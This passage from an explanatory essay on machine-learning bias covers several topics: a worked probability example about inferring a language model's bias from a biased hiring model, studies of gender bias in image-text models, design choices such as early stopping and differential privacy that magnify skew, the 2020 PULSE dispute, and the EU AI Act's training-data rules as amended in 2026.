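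- H: the language model has a bias that comes from its pretraining text. The probability is 0.5 if D is true and 0.3 if it is false.

Once we know whether D is true, E and H are independent, so E changes the probability of H only by changing the probability of D. Before any evidence, the probability of H is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46.

Suppose an auditor establishes E. Before the audit, the probability of E was 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and D accounted for 0.64 of that, so the probability of D rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The new probability of H is 0.94 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.49. Proving that the hiring model is biased raises the estimate for the language model by less than three percentage points.

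In general,

rise in H = (rise in D) × (probability of H if D is true − probability of H if D is false)

which here is 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. Both factors are small. D was already likely, so it had little room to rise, and H doesn't depend on it very much. Even conclusive proof of D would raise H only to 0.50.

The result changes a good deal under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | H before the finding | H after it |
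|---|---|---|
| As above | 46% | 49% |
| D has a probability of only 0.3 | 36% | 43% |
| H has a probability of 0.9 if D is true and 0.1 if not | 74% | 85% |
| Both of these changes | 34% | 61% |
| The hiring model is built on the language model | 46% | 58% |

The last row doesn't use the independence assumption. Instead, when D is true, H is assumed to have a probability of 0.6 if the hiring model is biased and 0.1 if it isn't, which still averages to 0.5. An auditor who finds bias in the hiring model then has some direct evidence about the language model inside it.

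The second row is a problem for anyone who argues from a common cause. People who make this argument are usually confident that past discrimination affected the data (D), and the more confident they are, the less they can learn about H from one more biased system. If they are certain of D, they learn nothing about H from the hiring model. Their argument is better understood as a reason for the 46%, the expectation of bias in a language model before testing it.

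By the same arithmetic, finding that a hiring model is unbiased is more informative than finding that it is biased, because bias was the expected result. Finding no bias lowers D to 0.5 and H to 0.40, a fall of six points.

Neither finding can replace a test of the language model itself. Suppose an audit flags 80% of biased models and 10% of unbiased ones. If it flags this model, the probability that the model is biased rises from 46% to 87%.

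These probabilities are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. H also doesn't specify the direction of the bias. Several recent language models favour women and Black applicants in hiring audits, although a shared history would lead one to expect the models to disadvantage the same people as employers do. An auditor who defined H as a bias against those groups in the finished assistant would have to account for post-training, which would further weaken the link to D.

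### Models trained on pictures and captions

Some systems are exposed to more than one of these kinds of bias, which makes it hard to defend the assumption that they are independent. An image-text model learns from pictures paired with captions, so it can be biased both by an unrepresentative selection of pictures and by the habits of the people who wrote the captions.

Suppose women are 15% of engineers but only 100 of the 1,000 engineers in a collection of web pictures. Captions use the word "engineer" for 80% of the men and 40% of the women. That gives 720 men and 40 women captioned as engineers, so women are about 5% of the pictures from which the model learns the word. Correcting the captions alone raises their share to 10%, correcting the selection alone raises it to about 8%, and correcting both raises it to 15%.

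*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured shares like this 5% in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs. The study used software to label the apparent gender of people in about 108 million of the pictures, then counted how often women and men appeared alongside particular words in the captions. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the collection, CLIP (which matches pictures to text) and Stable Diffusion (which generates pictures). This is strong evidence that the training pairs matter. But because the study counted pairs, its results, like the 5%, can't show whether the bias comes from the pictures or the captions.

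In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tried to separate the visual side of a model from its language side. They tested four models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 15 occupations, they generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers and had a person discard any that gave away the worker's gender. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When the researchers made the models guess, they mostly answered "male", even for occupations in which most workers are women. About 92% of American hairdressers are women, but the four models guessed "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers in the pictures.

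The researchers also measured the models' internal associations with a picture. These models divide a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which passes through the same layers as the text. At each layer, the researchers found the 20 gendered words whose lists of numbers were most similar to the patch's. If 15 were female words and five were male, the patch scored (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 (all male) to 1 (all female).

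For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply in the late layers. When the researchers gave a model the names of female-stereotyped occupations without a picture, the female association grew stronger in the late layers. They conclude that the associations come from the vision encoder, the part that first processes the picture, rather than from the language model.

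The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the late layers treat a picture of a florist differently from the word "florist". Pictures and words share those layers, so the fall in the scores could come from how the language model handles pictures. Vision encoders also often learn from captions. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), many conversational systems that can process pictures are built on CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together. Separating two pathways in a finished model is therefore not enough to distinguish the two faults in its training data.

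The study gives some evidence about when the bias arises. In one model, the female association already faded in the late layers before instruction training, though less than it did afterwards. The researchers doubt that a surplus of men in the training pictures fully explains the bias, because the models guessed "male" even for occupations whose pictures are unlikely to show mostly men.

To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions, someone would have to train four models: one on the original pairs, one with rebalanced pictures, one with rewritten captions, and one with both changes. Girrbach and colleagues' labels and computer-generated descriptions of individual people would be a useful starting point.

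Even within one image-text model, bias in how it handles pictures is a poor guide to bias in how it handles text. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models and found that bias about social groups depended heavily on whether they tested pictures, text or the two together. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) reports that further training on balanced data worked well when the model produced one group too often, but less well when it linked a group with particular attributes. These systems combine different routes to bias, so an auditor who finds one kind has good reason to look for the other, but she still needs a separate test and perhaps a separate remedy.

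### Design choices that make a skew worse

Learning algorithms may also share properties that magnify any skew in the data. In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Hooker argues that algorithms are not impartial and that a model does more than reflect its data. Better algorithm design, Hooker adds, can sometimes reduce harm with less effort than comprehensive data collection.

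*Bias in the Machine* summarises two conditions that Hooker sets for repairing data. Developers must know in advance which characteristics matter, and they must have complete, reliable labels for them. Few datasets meet both conditions. For example, a company can't balance its pictures by skin type if it never recorded skin type.

According to FinRegLab's summary, the design choices discussed in Hooker's article include how long a model is trained and whether it uses differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person in its data. Models tend to learn frequent patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops training early may lose accuracy mainly on small groups. Differential privacy typically caps each person's influence on the model and adds random noise. If 1,000 people from a large group and 10 from a small one each push the model by the maximum of one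 unit, and the noise is typically about 10 units, then the noise is about 1% of the large group's combined push but about as large as the small group's.

If one model loses accuracy on a small group for this reason, other models with the same design may do so too, whatever they predict. This evidence carries over mostly between cases of sampling bias. A wrong label on thousands of women's files is a frequent pattern, so a model can learn it early and despite the noise.

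A program that always gives the most likely answer exaggerates any skew in its training data, whether the skew comes from the labels, the sampling or the pretraining text. Shah and colleagues call this exaggeration overamplification.

### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about the relative importance of data and design after the release of PULSE. This program turns a heavily pixelated face into a sharp one by searching the output of StyleGAN, an existing face generator, for a realistic face that would look like the input when shrunk. A user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man.

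The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the posts that followed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the generator had learned mainly from white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had worked on *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

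The two agreed more about the causes than their quarrel suggests. LeCun said he had meant this particular system, and he listed features, model design, the training objective and deployment as other sources of bias. But he still said that data had become the main source, because modern networks learn their own features. Dirk Hovy pointed to his paper with Shah and Schwartz, in which data is only one of several sources of bias. Others objected that blaming data lets designers avoid responsibility for their own choices, an objection that no experiment on PULSE could settle.

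The critic El Mahdi El Mhamdi rightly argued that the penalty used in training matters too. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white with a squared penalty, while more people might look Black with an absolute penalty. In the simplest case, though, the effect goes the other way. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well show any of 100 people, 70 with a skin brightness of 1 and 30 with a brightness of 0. The squared penalty is lowest at the average, 0.7, and the absolute penalty is lowest at the median, 1, which is lighter.

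Two later tests are relevant to the original disagreement. PULSE's developers blamed unbalanced data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after they trained the system on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%, which still left many errors. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, and he got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama.

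Klingemann's result comes from one picture, not a systematic test, but it shows that the generator could produce darker faces that PULSE's search had missed. LeCun's explanation still accounts for the direction of the error, because a search that favours typical faces will return white ones only if the generator's typical face is white. The search method also affected how often the error occurred.

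A developer who knows that a program favours typical answers can predict that it will exaggerate a skew in its training data. But she has to examine the data or test the model to find out whether there is a skew and which group it affects.

### What European law asks of training data

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to make that examination. *Article 10* (European Commission), as amended in 2026, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them.

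Sampling bias is the easiest of the three routes to find in this wording. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting. Under the article, cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs also need particular attention. This happens when a lender's refusals determine which repayments it can observe.

The Act also covers label bias, but a developer could overlook it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes an explanatory passage of the Act that applies the quality requirements to data sets "including the labels". A hospital's cost records could still pass a check for errors, because they correctly record what each patient's care cost. A more useful provision requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who had to write down that cost measures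 need would at least have a chance to question that assumption.

Article 10's standards for training data fit pretraining text least well, because a corpus can be perfectly representative of what people write and still misrepresent engineers. It is also unclear whether those standards apply when a company builds a résumé screener on someone else's language model. The screener depends on a trained model, which suggests that they do. But for systems developed without training techniques, the article covers only the testing data, and a company that only wrote instructions for a bought-in model might claim that exception. If the standards do apply, the company may be unable to comply, since developers rarely disclose much about their corpora. The general duty to look for discriminatory biases is more promising, because an audit with matched résumés can find a bias without access to the corpus.

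The Act doesn't specify which tests are enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises policy in this area for not defining how to detect bias in practice. A developer might therefore only count the members of each group, which is easy, but in that paper's experiments wrong labels usually did more harm than underrepresentation.

Developers often need to know people's race or health to run any of these tests, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The amendment moved the exception for bias detection into a new article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* requires, among other conditions, that no other data, including synthetic data, would work and that the developer delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected. The exception now extends to developers of other AI systems and models, so a company may use such data to look for bias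 in a general-purpose language model, though the exception does not oblige it to look.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of them were due to start. The start date for the listed uses, including employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys, the European Commission gives 2 August 2028.
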